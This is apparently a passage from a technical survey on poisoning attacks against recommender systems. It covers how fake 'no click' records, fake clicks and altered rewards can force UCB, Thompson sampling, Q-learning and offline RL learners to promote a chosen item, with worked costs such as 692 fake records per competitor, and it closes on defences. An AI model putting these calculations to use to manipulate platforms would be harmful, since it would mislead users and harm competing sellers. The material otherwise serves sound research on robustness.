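A fake "no click" weakens a competitor by lowering its average reward. It also shrinks the competitor's exploration bonus, because UCB counts it as a showing.

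### The suppression lemma

The attacker first calculates a benchmark from the target's own record:

benchmark = target's average so far − 2β − 3σδ₀

As before, β allows for error in the target's average and σ measures how much rewards vary. The attacker chooses the margin δ₀. According to the suppression lemma, once a competitor with n records has an average at or below the benchmark, UCB very probably won't show it again before round

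e^(n · δ₀²)

The reasoning is similar to that for altered rewards. While ln t < n · δ₀², the competitor's bonus, 3σ√(ln t / n), is smaller than 3σδ₀. The competitor's index therefore stays below the target's average minus 2β, and the target's average very probably never falls that low.

The length of the suppression grows exponentially with the number of records. With δ₀ = 0.2, a competitor with 173 records stays hidden until about round 1,000, and one with 346 records stays hidden until about round 1,000,000. An attacker who wants to control a million rounds therefore waits until the site has shown the competitor 346 times and then pushes the competitor's average down to the benchmark.

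Suppose the competitor's average is 0.6 and the benchmark is 0.2. If rewards could take any value, one fake record would be enough, but its reward would have to be −138.2. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the attacker needs more records:

fake records = showings × (competitor's average − benchmark) / (benchmark − lowest reward)

This gives 346 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 692 fake "no click" records. The competitor's genuine clicks are now spread over 1,038 records instead of 346, so its average is 0.2. On a site with ten items, the attacker adds 6,228 records for the nine competitors, and the target still gets more than 99% of the million rounds. Fewer records would be enough, because the calculation leaves out the effect of the fake records on the competitor's bonus.

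The lemma has a more general version for algorithms that show a clearly inferior item only a limited number of times. Against epsilon-greedy, the fake records have to outweigh the random showings still to come. On the news site that chose at random in 10% of a million rounds, each competitor was shown at random about 10,000 times. With cautious estimates of 0.6 for the competitor and 0.2 for the target, the attacker would need more than 20,000 fake records per competitor instead of 692.

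### How good the target has to be

For clicks, a benchmark of 0.2 corresponds to an average of 0.82 if the site has shown the target 346 times too. The average has to exceed the benchmark by the margin 3σδ₀, which is 0.3 because σ is 0.5, plus 2β, which is 0.32 for ten items and a 5% chance of failure. A target with an average of 0.82 would beat the competitor without any help. The example is more realistic for a reward that varies less, such as a measure of dwell time with σ = 0.1, where the same benchmark corresponds to an average of about 0.32.

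With clicks, the attacker has to wait for a more precise estimate of the target's average. A target with a click rate of 50% needs just over 1,000 showings before its benchmark rises above zero. Meanwhile, the site also shows the competitors, and the number of fake records grows in proportion to their showings.

The benchmark also has to be clearly higher than the lowest possible reward, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With the same competitor, a benchmark of 0.05 requires 3,806 fake records and a benchmark of 0.01 requires 20,414. If the benchmark is zero, no number of fake records is enough, because adding zeros to a record that contains clicks never brings its average to zero.

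Zeng and colleagues state this requirement in two forms. The cost limit in their theorem makes sense only if the target's average exceeds the lowest reward by more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, where β(1) is the allowance for error after a single showing. With ten items and clicks as the reward, 3β(1) alone is about 5.4, so no click rate can meet this condition. The weaker form requires only that the benchmark exceed the lowest reward by some fixed amount at injection, which a popular target with a long record can meet.

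Choosing a smaller δ₀ doesn't make the attack work for an unpopular target. If users click on the target 1% of the time, δ₀ has to be below 0.0067 to keep the benchmark positive. The attacker would then have to wait until the site had shown each competitor more than 310,000 times, which for nine competitors would take more rounds than there are.

### One batch or many

Hundreds of bad reviews on the same day might trigger an alarm. Zeng and colleagues therefore also describe a periodic attack, which adds at most a fixed number of fake records at a time and then pauses. If g is the gap between the target's average minus 2β and the competitor's new average, the competitor stays hidden until about round

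e^(n · (g / 3σ)²)

The attacker adds the next batch before then. Because the site doesn't show the competitor during the pauses, the competitor collects no genuine clicks, and the total number of fake records is the same as in the one-off attack.

This reasoning holds only if the first batch pushes the competitor's average below the target's. In the example, five fake records lower the competitor's average only from 0.60 to 0.59. If the target's average is below 0.59, g is negative. The formula still gives a waiting time because it squares g, but UCB would keep showing the competitor during the pause. A platform that limits how quickly an item can collect feedback can therefore remove the guarantee, although the attack might still work in practice.

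Zeng and colleagues tested the attacks in simulations with ten films from MovieLens, drawing rewards from the films' actual ratings. The periodic attack added at most five fake records per batch. Over 100,000 rounds, both the one-off and the periodic attack made UCB settle on the target, but the same number of fake records added at random times did not.

Many of the randomly timed records probably came too late. Once a competitor with an average of 0.6 has been shown 10,000 times, 692 fake records lower its average only to 0.56. Timing clearly matters, but spreading the records randomly over the whole run is an easy strategy to beat. Adding them in a burst near the beginning would have better tested whether the attacker needs to know the learner's exact averages and counts.

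In another simulation, Thompson sampling showed the worst of ten items 99.99% of the time over a million rounds, after an average of only 17.65 fake records in total. This figure doesn't apply to clicks, which can't be negative. The settings imply that the attack began when a competitor had been shown 14 times. Two fake rewards of zero would then lower the best item's average from 0.90 to 0.79, still far above the worst item's 0.45. The fake rewards must therefore have been well below zero, although genuine rewards varied by only about 0.05 around each item's average.

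### Fake records in the log before launch

An operator can give a new bandit a "warm start" by training it on a log of earlier interactions. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who can add fake records to this log but can do nothing after launch. They focus on targets that earn almost no reward.

Suppose users click on the target 1.6% of the time. To keep a competitor hidden through suppression alone, the attacker has to shrink that competitor's bonus below 0.016. For ten items and a million rounds, this takes about 115,000 fake records per competitor, or just over a million in total.

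The attacker can save most of these records by also adding fake clicks for the target. Let ρ be the average reward that the attacker wants the target to keep until the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. Genuine users rarely click on the target, so over T rounds their responses dilute the fake clicks. Keeping the average at ρ therefore takes about

promotion = T · ρ

fake clicks. Each of the K − 1 competitors needs enough records for its bonus, 3σ√(ln T / n), to fit below ρ. Solving for n and adding up the competitors gives

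suppression = 9σ² (K − 1) ln T / ρ²

A higher ρ makes promotion more expensive and suppression cheaper. For ten items, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the costs are:

| ρ | Fake clicks for the target | Fake "no clicks" for competitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 40,000 | 174,900 | 214,900 |
| 0.082 | 82,400 | 41,200 | 123,600 |
| 0.160 | 160,000 | 10,900 | 170,900 |

To find the minimum, set the derivative of the total to zero:

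T = 2 · 9σ² (K − 1) ln T / ρ³

Multiplying both sides by ρ gives promotion = 2 × suppression. The attack that needs the fewest records therefore uses two thirds of them to promote the target and one third to suppress the competitors. Raising ρ by 1% increases the number of promotion records by 1% but reduces the number of suppression records by about 2%, so the two changes cancel when there are twice as many promotion records as suppression records.

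Solving for ρ and adding the two costs gives a total of

3 · [9σ² (K − 1) T² ln T / 4]^(1/3)

which grows in proportion to T^(2/3) · (K ln T)^(1/3). In the example it is about 124,000 records. This is only the leading term, and the exact number is somewhat higher because the fake clicks also count as showings of the target.

Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack can do substantially better if it must make UCB show such a target in every round after launch. They also prove that any attack nearly this efficient must use about two thirds of its records for promotion. When an item is unpopular, a seller who buys reviews for it is therefore closer to the most efficient strategy than an attacker who only suppresses its competitors.

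### When promotion is worth the cost

By the same calculation, the attacker gains nothing by promoting a target whose genuine average is already above the best value of ρ. With ten items, this threshold is a click rate of 8.2% over a million rounds and about 4% over ten million.

Above the line, suppression alone needs the fewest fake records, and for a target whose average is well above zero, that number grows only with K ln T. At a click rate of 30%, about 3,000 fake records are enough for a million rounds. Ten times as many rounds would raise that number by only 17%. For a target with an average near zero, the same increase in rounds would raise the number almost fivefold, to about 600,000.

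In practice, the attacker may not know whether the target needs promotion. The construction by Zeng and colleagues uses a cautious estimate from the genuine records in the log. With only five genuine records per item, that estimate is zero for every item, so the attacker would add fake users to promote the target even if it were popular.

An earlier attack, described in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021), also promoted a target item but required an extreme amount of manipulation if that item was unpopular. The attacker can change the rewards of all items but can't see which one the learner shows. The attacker sets every reward to 0 for a time, then raises the target's to 1 while keeping the others at 0, and finally stops. In a simulation with two items whose rewards averaged 0.9 and 0.8, altering the first 100 of 50,000 rounds made the UCB algorithm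 choose the inferior item almost exclusively for the rest.

The amount of fake feedback this attack needs grows in proportion to K ln T / μ², where K is the number of items, T is the number of rounds and μ is the target's average reward. With ten items, a million rounds and a click rate of 1.6%, this is about half a million before any constant factor, and it grows without bound as μ approaches zero. The attack on the warm-start log still works when μ is zero.

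Harming the learner is easier than promoting a particular item. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves that, even with bounded rewards, an attacker can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, by altering feedback by a total of order ln T. It also proves that the attacker needs a total change of at least this order. An attacker who only wants the learner to fail can promote whichever inferior item is easiest, whereas a seller has to promote their own product, even if it is unpopular.

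The two-thirds rule also holds for the attack on Thompson sampling, because Thompson sampling's uncertainty shrinks with more records at the same rate as UCB's bonus. It doesn't hold for epsilon-greedy, which shows competitors at random however many records they have, so the fake "no clicks" have to offset the genuine clicks from those showings. The number of fake records needed for suppression then falls in proportion to 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ², and the attack needs the fewest records in total when it divides them equally. If the share of random rounds is 10/t, an attack with ten items and a million rounds needs about 31,000 fake records, a quarter of the number for UCB.

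### A test with an unpopular film

Zeng and colleagues tested the warm-start attack on MovieLens-25M, a collection of 25 million film ratings. They counted a rating of four stars or more as a reward of 1 and any other rating as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, which had the lowest share of positive ratings in the collection, with 11 of 669 viewers giving it four stars or more. It competed against the most frequently rated of the other films. Each film began with five genuine records, and the simulation drew all further genuine rewards at random from that film's ratings.

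After launch, UCB showed *Glitter* in every round of every run, for every number of films and rounds tested. For comparison, another attacker waited until after launch and changed the reward to zero whenever UCB showed a competitor. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB still showed competitors in nearly half a million rounds, and this attacker had to intervene in each of them. As the number of rounds grew, the size of the warm-start attack approached the predicted leading term, and the share of its records that were for *Glitter* approached two thirds.

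Thompson sampling also showed only *Glitter* after launch. With the smallest number of films, changing rewards after launch required less manipulation, but Thompson sampling still chose competing films in some rounds under that attack.

These results support the mathematics, but a real platform is unlikely to have a log like this one. It covers ten films and contains 50 genuine records and more than 120,000 fake ones. An operator could notice that almost all the users were new without a sophisticated detector. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of how many fake records are needed apply only when the genuine log is small. A longer genuine log makes averages harder to move but also reduces the uncertainty UCB assigns to each item, so it could change both the number of fake records needed and how the attacker should divide them.

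### Personalisation, detection and changing tastes

In both models, each item has one average reward for all users. A personalised recommender estimates rewards from features of users and items, so a fake response also affects the estimates for other items and users. This can help an attacker whose fake accounts resemble the intended audience, but it can make some target items impossible to promote with only a few fake responses.

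*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three items, each described by two numbers. The target is (0, 1) and its competitors are (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The learner multiplies the first number by a weight v and the second by a weight w, then adds the results. The true weights are both 1, so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1.

If the learner shows the target most of the time, it learns from genuine responses that w is 1. The competitors' estimated rewards are then 2 + v and 2 − v. Whatever v the attacker suggests, at least one of these is 2 or more, while the target's estimated reward is 1. The attack would be possible without the third item, because v = −2 would reduce the remaining competitor's estimated reward to 0. Wang, Xu and Wang study altered rewards, but the argument should also apply to fake records as long as genuine showings of the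 target vastly outnumber them.

Neither model includes a filter. If a filter silently removed 90% of the 692 records in the earlier example, the competitor's average would fall only to 0.50 instead of 0.20. An attacker who could see the learner's averages would notice and add more records, but one who couldn't would have to guess how many had counted. Each additional attempt would also expose more accounts to detection. Zeng and colleagues leave the interaction between attackers and filters to future work.

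The models also assume that an item's average reward never changes. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) instead studies average rewards that shift abruptly. Recommenders often face such shifts, for example when a song goes out of fashion or a cold spell increases demand for sleeping bags.

A learner can adapt by giving old records less weight or discarding them. If it used only the last 50,000 rounds, fake records from before launch would soon stop counting, and the attacker would have to keep adding new ones. But forgetting alone is not a reliable defence, because the learner would discard genuine records too, giving each new fake record more influence on the average. Yang, Liu and Lai, in *Stochastic Bandits with Non-stationary Rewards*, prove that when average rewards change, an attacker who can alter feedback can still make learners choose an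 inferior item most of the time with little total alteration. It is not known whether fake accounts could do the same without access to genuine feedback.

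## Altering rewards when the recommender plans for the long term

In a simple bandit, a false reward for the stove changes only the stove's average reward. A recommender that plans ahead also credits each item with the rewards that come after it, so a false reward for the stove also changes the estimated value of every item that tends to lead shoppers to the stove, even if the rewards for those items are genuine.

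### How a false reward spreads

Suppose the camping shop uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9, and shoppers who see the lantern then reach a state in which the stove has the highest Q-value. If an attacker adds 1 to every reward for the stove in that state, the stove's Q-value there rises by 1, and the lantern's Q-value in the previous state rises by 0.9. If the lantern already had the highest Q-value in the previous state, an item that leads to that state gains 0.81. An attacker who adds 1 to every reward in every state raises every Q-value by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10 if sessions never end.

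The update formula passes only the value of a state's best item back to earlier states, which limits how far a change in rewards spreads. Suppose the best item has a Q-value of 5 and the stove has 3. Adding 1 to the stove's rewards has no effect on earlier states, because the stove is still not the best item. Adding 3 raises the stove's Q-value to 6, so the state's best value rises by 1 and the items that lead to this state gain 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

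Lowering rewards often affects earlier states less than raising them does. If the second-best item has a Q-value of 4.9, the recommender switches to it as soon as the best item's value falls below that. The Q-values of earlier items then fall by at most 0.09, however much the attacker subtracts from the best item. Against bandits, lowering rewards usually took less manipulation than raising them, but it is a poor way to influence earlier states when the catalogue is full of similar items.

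### How far false rewards can move the Q-values

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much this spread can help a white-box attacker who may change each reward by at most Δ. The learner uses Q-learning and shows a random item in a fixed share of rounds. An attack is feasible if the expected number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values conflict with the target policy is finite, even if learning continues forever.

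Their first theorem compares the learner's Q-values with Q*, the values it would learn without an attack. Eventually, every Q-value stays within these limits:

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

The proof uses two imaginary learners that go through the same states and show the same items as the real one. One has Δ added to every reward, and the other has Δ subtracted. At every update, the real learner's Q-values lie between theirs. The imaginary learners face ordinary, stable problems, so their Q-values settle at Q* plus or minus Δ/(1 − γ), the sum of Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …. The theorem requires the learner to keep trying every item in every state and to gradually reduce its step size. A shop that kept the step size constant to follow changing tastes would not meet the second requirement.

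The limits show when an attack must fail. The attacker can lower the best item's Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the target item's by the same amount. Let L be the best item's lead over the best item that the attacker would accept, measured in the state where this lead is largest. The attacker can't enforce the target policy if

Δ < (1 − γ) · L / 2

The learner may still make other mistakes. To rule those out, Δ has to stay below the same expression with L replaced by the smallest lead, across all states, that the best item has over the second-best. That guarantee is of little use in a large catalogue, where the second-best item is often almost as good as the best. The limit based on L is more useful because it is higher for an attacker who promotes a poor item.

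Zhang and colleagues also prove that a feasible attack exists whenever

Δ > (1 + γ) · L / 2

They construct it by working backwards. In the states that matter to the attacker, they raise the Q-values of accepted items by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower those of all other items by the same amount. They then calculate the rewards that produce these Q-values, and the attacker feeds those rewards to the learner. Raising one Q-value by 1 takes an extra reward of 1 if the next state's value stays the same. If the attack also lowers the next state's value by 1, the attacker has to add another γ to the reward to compensate, hence the factor 1 + γ.

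Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart. The gap in reward between good and bad items has to grow relative to the largest change that an attacker can make. Multiplying all rewards by ten would not achieve this, because a false click would also count ten times as much.

### The role of the discount factor

Suppose that after a tent purchase the lantern has a Q-value of 10 and the stove has 8, and that the attacker wants the shop to recommend the stove. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the attacker can lower the lantern's Q-value by at most 1 and raise the stove's by at most 1, which only just closes the gap of 2. The attack is therefore impossible if Δ is below 0.1, and it is guaranteed to be possible if Δ is above 1.9.

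| γ | Attack impossible below | Attack guaranteed possible above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

The two thresholds are equal for a learner that looks only one step ahead. The more weight a learner gives to later rewards, the wider the range between the thresholds, where the theorems give no answer.

Inside that range, the outcome depends on whether the two items lead to different futures. If the lantern and the stove lead to the same next state, that state's value adds the same amount to each, and a fixed change to the rewards can reverse their order only if Δ is greater than 1, whatever γ is. If they lead to sequences of states that never meet, the attacker can add Δ to every reward from the stove onward and subtract Δ from every reward from the lantern onward. With γ = 0.9, any Δ above 0.1 is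 enough in an endless session. If the session ends after ten recommendations, the attacker needs a Δ of about 0.15.

Planning for the long term therefore doesn't automatically make a recommender easier to manipulate. It helps an attacker little in a shop where one recommendation hardly affects what the shopper does next. A video service may be more exposed if the first video determines the topic for the rest of the evening. The attacker could then make smaller changes to individual rewards, but would have to make them throughout the session. Most of the industrial systems described earlier score one item or list at a time, so they are closest to the first row of the table. The music recommender of Matveev and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and the JD.com simulation used 0.95, but the theorems assume a recommender that learns from a table of Q-values, which neither does.

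A limit of 0.1 is hard to apply to clicks, because an attacker can't fake part of a click. But the proof also works if the attacker can alter only a random share of responses. The limit then applies to the average change, which is this share multiplied by the largest possible change. In the example with γ = 0.9, the attack is impossible if the attacker controls less than 10% of responses and can change each reward by at most 1, the value of a click. If the attacker can turn skips into purchases worth 5, this threshold falls to 2%. At γ = 0.99 and with the same gap, the two thresholds would be 1% and 0.2%.

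The discount factor also affects how much harm a changed policy can do. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) gives an upper limit on the reward lost when false data shifts a policy's probabilities by a given amount. One term of this limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. Actual losses may grow much more slowly than this limit.

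### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Zhang and colleagues construct a fixed attack for their upper threshold. Each false reward depends only on the state and the item, not on the learner's current estimates. The learner in effect faces a stable but false environment and eventually learns the best policy for it.

False rewards can take a very long time to work, because the learner has to visit a state before they can change its behavior there. Suppose the states form a row and the learner starts at the right end, where moving right reaches a goal and returns it to the start. Its current policy always moves right, but it takes a random action in 10% of steps, and half of those go left. On average, it needs 20 steps to reach the state one place to the left of the start, 420 for two places, 8,040 for three and about 153,000 for four. Each additional place multiplies the time by about 19, so the time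 to reach the far end grows exponentially with the length of the row.

An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current Q-values, so it can steer the learner to the target states. Zhang and colleagues call their version the Fast Adaptive Attack. The attacker ranks the target states by distance from the start and begins with the farthest. It uses false rewards to teach the learner the shortest route to that state and then the target action there. It then moves on to the next state without changing what the learner has learned in earlier target states. The attacker begins with the farthest state because a learner taught to turn right at a nearby state might never reach the states further left.

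At each step, the attacker calculates what the Q-value would be after an honest update and adds just enough reward to put the wanted action ahead:

δ = (Q-value of the best unwanted action − Q-value after an honest update + margin) / α

If the learner takes an unwanted action, the attacker lowers the reward for that action in the same way. Because of the division by α, this method works best on a learner that updates its estimates quickly. Suppose an honest update would leave the stove at 8 and the lantern at 10. With α = 0.9, a false reward of about 2.2 puts the stove ahead in one update. With α = 0.1, as in the earlier example with Maya, the false reward must be about 20, four times the reward for a purchase. An attacker limited to smaller changes would need several updates.

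For k target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values conflict with the target policy is at most

k · S · A · H / (1 − ε) + A / (1 − ε) · (A/ε)ᵏ · D

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the maximum length of a session and ε the share of random actions. D is the average time the learner needs to get from one state to another by the most direct policy, taken for the pair of states where this time is longest. In grid-like environments, this limit grows only polynomially with the number of states if there are few target states and Δ is large enough for every change the attack requires.

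The same formula is much less alarming for a shop with many items. With 1,000 items, ε = 0.1 and three target states, (A/ε)ᵏ alone is 10¹². An actual attack might be far faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Steering matters less if users reach the target state without help. A stove manufacturer that wants to reach people who have just bought a tent could wait for them to arrive. An adaptive attack helps most when users reach the target state only after an unusual series of recommendations.

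### The chain experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested these results on a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except at the left end, where it should keep walking into the wall. The learner used γ = 0.9 and α = 0.9, and took random actions 10% of the time.

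In this chain, no attack can succeed in the long run if Δ is below 0.0069. A fixed attack is guaranteed to work above 0.132, and the Fast Adaptive Attack has all the freedom it needs at 1. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs:

| Attack | Maximum change per reward, Δ | Rounds off target, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, improved by a learning algorithm | 1 | 13 |

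Adaptation alone doesn't explain the difference between 9,430 and 30, because the adaptive attack could also make changes five times as large. The fixed attack's result is close to the 8,040 steps calculated above for reaching a state three places away. The left end is three places from the start, so the long delay probably comes mainly from waiting for the learner to reach it.

When fixed and adaptive attacks had the same limit of Δ = 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states, the cost of the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while that of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. With Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks on the original chain did no better than fixed ones, so an attacker who can make only small changes gains little from watching the learner.

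All the attacks also worked with Δ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.132. Attacks are guaranteed to succeed above that threshold but may also succeed below it. Zhang and colleagues note that the exact threshold for fixed attacks is lower and can be found by solving an optimization problem. The runs lasted only 100,000 rounds, so they don't show whether the attacks at 0.1 would have kept working indefinitely.

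The improved attack in the table came from a second reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned to choose false rewards by observing how they changed the victim's Q-values. It never achieved all the target actions when it started from scratch, but starting from the Fast Adaptive Attack, it made that attack faster. For one target policy in a ten-by-ten grid, it needed about 500 steps instead of 1,000.

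The experiment used a toy environment, a chain with two actions, fixed rewards and one learner, rather than a recommender. It shows that the mechanism works when an attacker can read every Q-value and the learner moves 90% of the way to each new estimate. A recommender with thousands of items, noisy responses and a small step size would learn more slowly from both genuine and false rewards.

### Attacks without knowledge of the learner

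Large recommenders use neural networks instead of tables, and outsiders can't inspect them. Several attacks work anyway by relying on the learner to maximize its rewards well. The attacker invents a second reward function under which the wrong policy is best and lets the learner see only those rewards. A good learner will then find the wrong policy, whatever algorithm it uses. The attacks on low-regret bandits relied on the same idea.

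*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) used this approach simply to make learners perform badly. In most tests, changing the rewards in a small fraction of training steps was enough to substantially worsen the policies that several widely used algorithms learned.

Making a learner adopt a particular policy is harder. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this by leaving the reward alone when the learner takes the target action and subtracting a penalty otherwise:

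false reward = true reward − Δ × distance between the chosen action and the target action

The distance runs from 0 to 1. If the actions are separate items, it is 0 for the target item and 1 for all the others. Xu and Singh call this an "adaptive target attack", but in Zhang and colleagues' terms it is a fixed attack, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the learner has learned.

The attack changes rewards less as the learner starts to choose the correct actions. Suppose a competent learner chooses a wrong action in 5% of rounds while it learns and has a 1% chance of not learning at all. Over 240,000 rounds with Δ = 3, the theorem limits the expected total change to 0.06 × 240,000 × 3 = 43,200. An attack that also adds 3 whenever the learner chooses correctly would change the rewards by a total of 720,000.

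Xu and Singh tested both methods on simulated control tasks, such as driving a car up a hill. With the same total budget for each, the attack that also rewarded target actions ran out early, and the learner then received genuine rewards that contradicted what it had learned. The penalty-only attack lasted longer and kept the learner closer to the target policy, but it stopped working when Δ was too small, as the theory for Q-tables would suggest.

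The attacker in these experiments doesn't know the learning algorithm or how actions change the state, but it sees every action and can alter the reward before the learner receives it. Someone with a few hundred fake accounts doesn't have this kind of control over feedback from a platform's real users.

Other attackers try to learn about the environment during the attack. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack on a series of unknown learners in an unknown environment and proves that it performs nearly as well as the best white-box attack. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker changes both the rewards and which state comes next, and a learner in a simulated maze ends up with the attacker's policy. In a recommender, changing the next state would mean altering what a user sees or does next.

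In the two-stage method of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker first uses false rewards to lead the learner to the target policy, which also produces records of how that policy performs. The attacker then uses these records to estimate how large a penalty the other actions need. Under certain technical conditions, the total change to the rewards grows no faster than the number of sessions to the power of ¾, so the average change per session falls over time. But the limit on the total also contains factors for the number of features and the session length. With ten features, a session length of ten and a million sessions, those factors alone push the limit above the largest total change possible. The theorem therefore describes long-run growth but gives little information about the total change at that scale.

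They also used four simulated tasks to check their test, which predicts whether an attack can succeed with little change to the rewards. Attacks produced the intended behavior in 97% to 100% of the environments the test had classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it had classed as resistant. When the estimated rewards were noisy, the test became unreliable for borderline cases, giving its original answer in only 60% of them at the highest noise level. An operator using the test on estimated data could therefore trust clear results much more than borderline ones.

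### Poisoning a stored log

An attacker who can change a recommender's rewards as it explores can also influence what data it collects. If good items receive bad rewards early on, the recommender may stop showing them and never collect the data that would correct the error. The attacker can't influence data collection this way if the operator trains the recommender on a stored log. The attacker can change the rewards in the log, but the log still contains examples of good recommendations.

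If the attacker knows the whole environment, the smallest successful change is a standard optimization problem. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker who looks for the reward function closest to the true one under which the target policy beats every alternative by a chosen margin. If the camping shop looks only one step ahead and the attacker wants the chair to lead by 0.05, the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, gives:

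| | Lantern | Stove | Chair (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Poisoned reward | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.233 |

Both competitors end up exactly 0.05 behind the chair. Genuine data would rarely produce such a tie, and Banihashem and colleagues use such ties to infer what the true rewards might have been. An attacker could avoid the tie by making slightly larger changes.

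*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies an attacker who has the complete log but doesn't know which algorithm the operator will use. The attacker trains one model on the log with the sign of every reward reversed, which produces a bad policy, and several more with the signs unchanged, which produce good policies. The attacker then raises the rewards of logged actions that resemble the bad policy's choices and lowers the rewards of actions that resemble the good policies' choices.

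They tested this on records of simulated walking and running robots. The targeted attack could change the rewards by no more in total than reversing the sign of 30% of them at random. Higher scores mean better performance:

| Robot and source of the data | No attack | 30% reversed at random | Targeted attack | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert policies | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
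| Hopper, medium and expert policies | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, training records | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, one medium policy | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, training records | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, training records | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The targeted attack did more damage than random reversal in five of the six cases. In two cases, an attack adapted from work on learners that collect their own data did even more. Randomly reversing 30% of the rewards made little difference in most cases, so random errors are evidently a weak test of robustness. The targeted attack was far from subtle, since it could change a single reward by up to twice the largest reward in the log. Even so, the robot kept more than three quarters of its score in four of the six cases.

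The row for Walker2D with one medium policy shows a different kind of protection, since the score fell only from 81.8 to 67.7 even when every reward had the wrong sign. Algorithms for stored data are usually "pessimistic", meaning they avoid actions with little data in the log. When all the data come from one reasonably good policy, such an algorithm has few bad examples to imitate, whatever the rewards are.

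A pessimistic recommender might likewise avoid promoting an item that the old policy rarely showed. That would make obscure items harder to promote with false rewards, but good new items would also be less likely to be recommended.

### Rarely shown items and importance weights

The corrected version of REINFORCE that Chen and colleagues used at YouTube instead gives extra weight to records of rarely shown items. The figures below for the effect on false rewards are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

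Because the algorithm multiplies each update by the importance weight w = π/β, an attacker who adds δ to the reward of one logged recommendation changes the update by

η · (π/β) · δ · ∇ log π

Suppose the old policy showed the folding chair 0.1% of the time and the new policy would show it 1% of the time. A false purchase that adds 5 to the reward then counts as 50. For an item that both policies show equally often, it counts as 5. The same false reward also increases the updates for earlier recommendations in the session, by γδ for the one before, γ²δ for the one before that, and so on, each multiplied by its own weight.

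This gives an attacker more influence per record, but not more influence per altered share of an item's records. Among N logged recommendations, the chair appears about N · β times. If the attacker alters a share p of those, their combined weight is

N · β · p · (π/β) = N · p · π

and β cancels out. An attacker who alters 2% of the chair's records has the same total effect whether the old policy showed the chair often or rarely. But in a log of a million recommendations, 2% is 20 records for an item with β = 0.1% and 2,000 for one with β = 10%. An obscure item is cheaper to promote for the same reason that an average of few records is easy to move. The importance weight restores this sensitivity, which the uncorrected algorithm lacked because it favored items with a lot of past exposure.

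The weight can also grow during training. If false rewards raise the chair's probability from 1% to 5%, the same records count 50 times instead of 10 the next time the learner uses them. A cap stops this growth. With YouTube's cap of e³, or about 20, the weight stops increasing once the chair's probability passes 2%. With a cap of e⁵, it would keep increasing until the probability reached nearly 15%.

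YouTube's correction for showing several videos at once adds another factor, K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, which the cap on w doesn't limit. For K = 16, the combined multipliers are:

| Item | β | π | w | Combined, no cap | Combined, w capped at e³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Rare but promising | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 138 | 138 |
| Rare but strongly favoured | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 371 | 149 |

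A false reward for a rare but promising item therefore gets a multiplier more than a thousand times that of a false reward for an established item, and the cap makes no difference until π is more than 20 times β. The cap also applies to genuine rewards, so lowering it would slow the rise of good items that the old policy rarely showed. Raising it is risky too, since YouTube's engineers linked the drop in watch time at e⁵ to overfitting to a few lucky rewards. A learner can't distinguish lucky rewards from false ones, so it could overfit to false rewards in the same way.

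Matveev and colleagues set their cap at 0.5. Every record whose weight would otherwise exceed it counts the same, so a rare track whose probability has risen tenfold gets no more weight than one whose probability hasn't changed.

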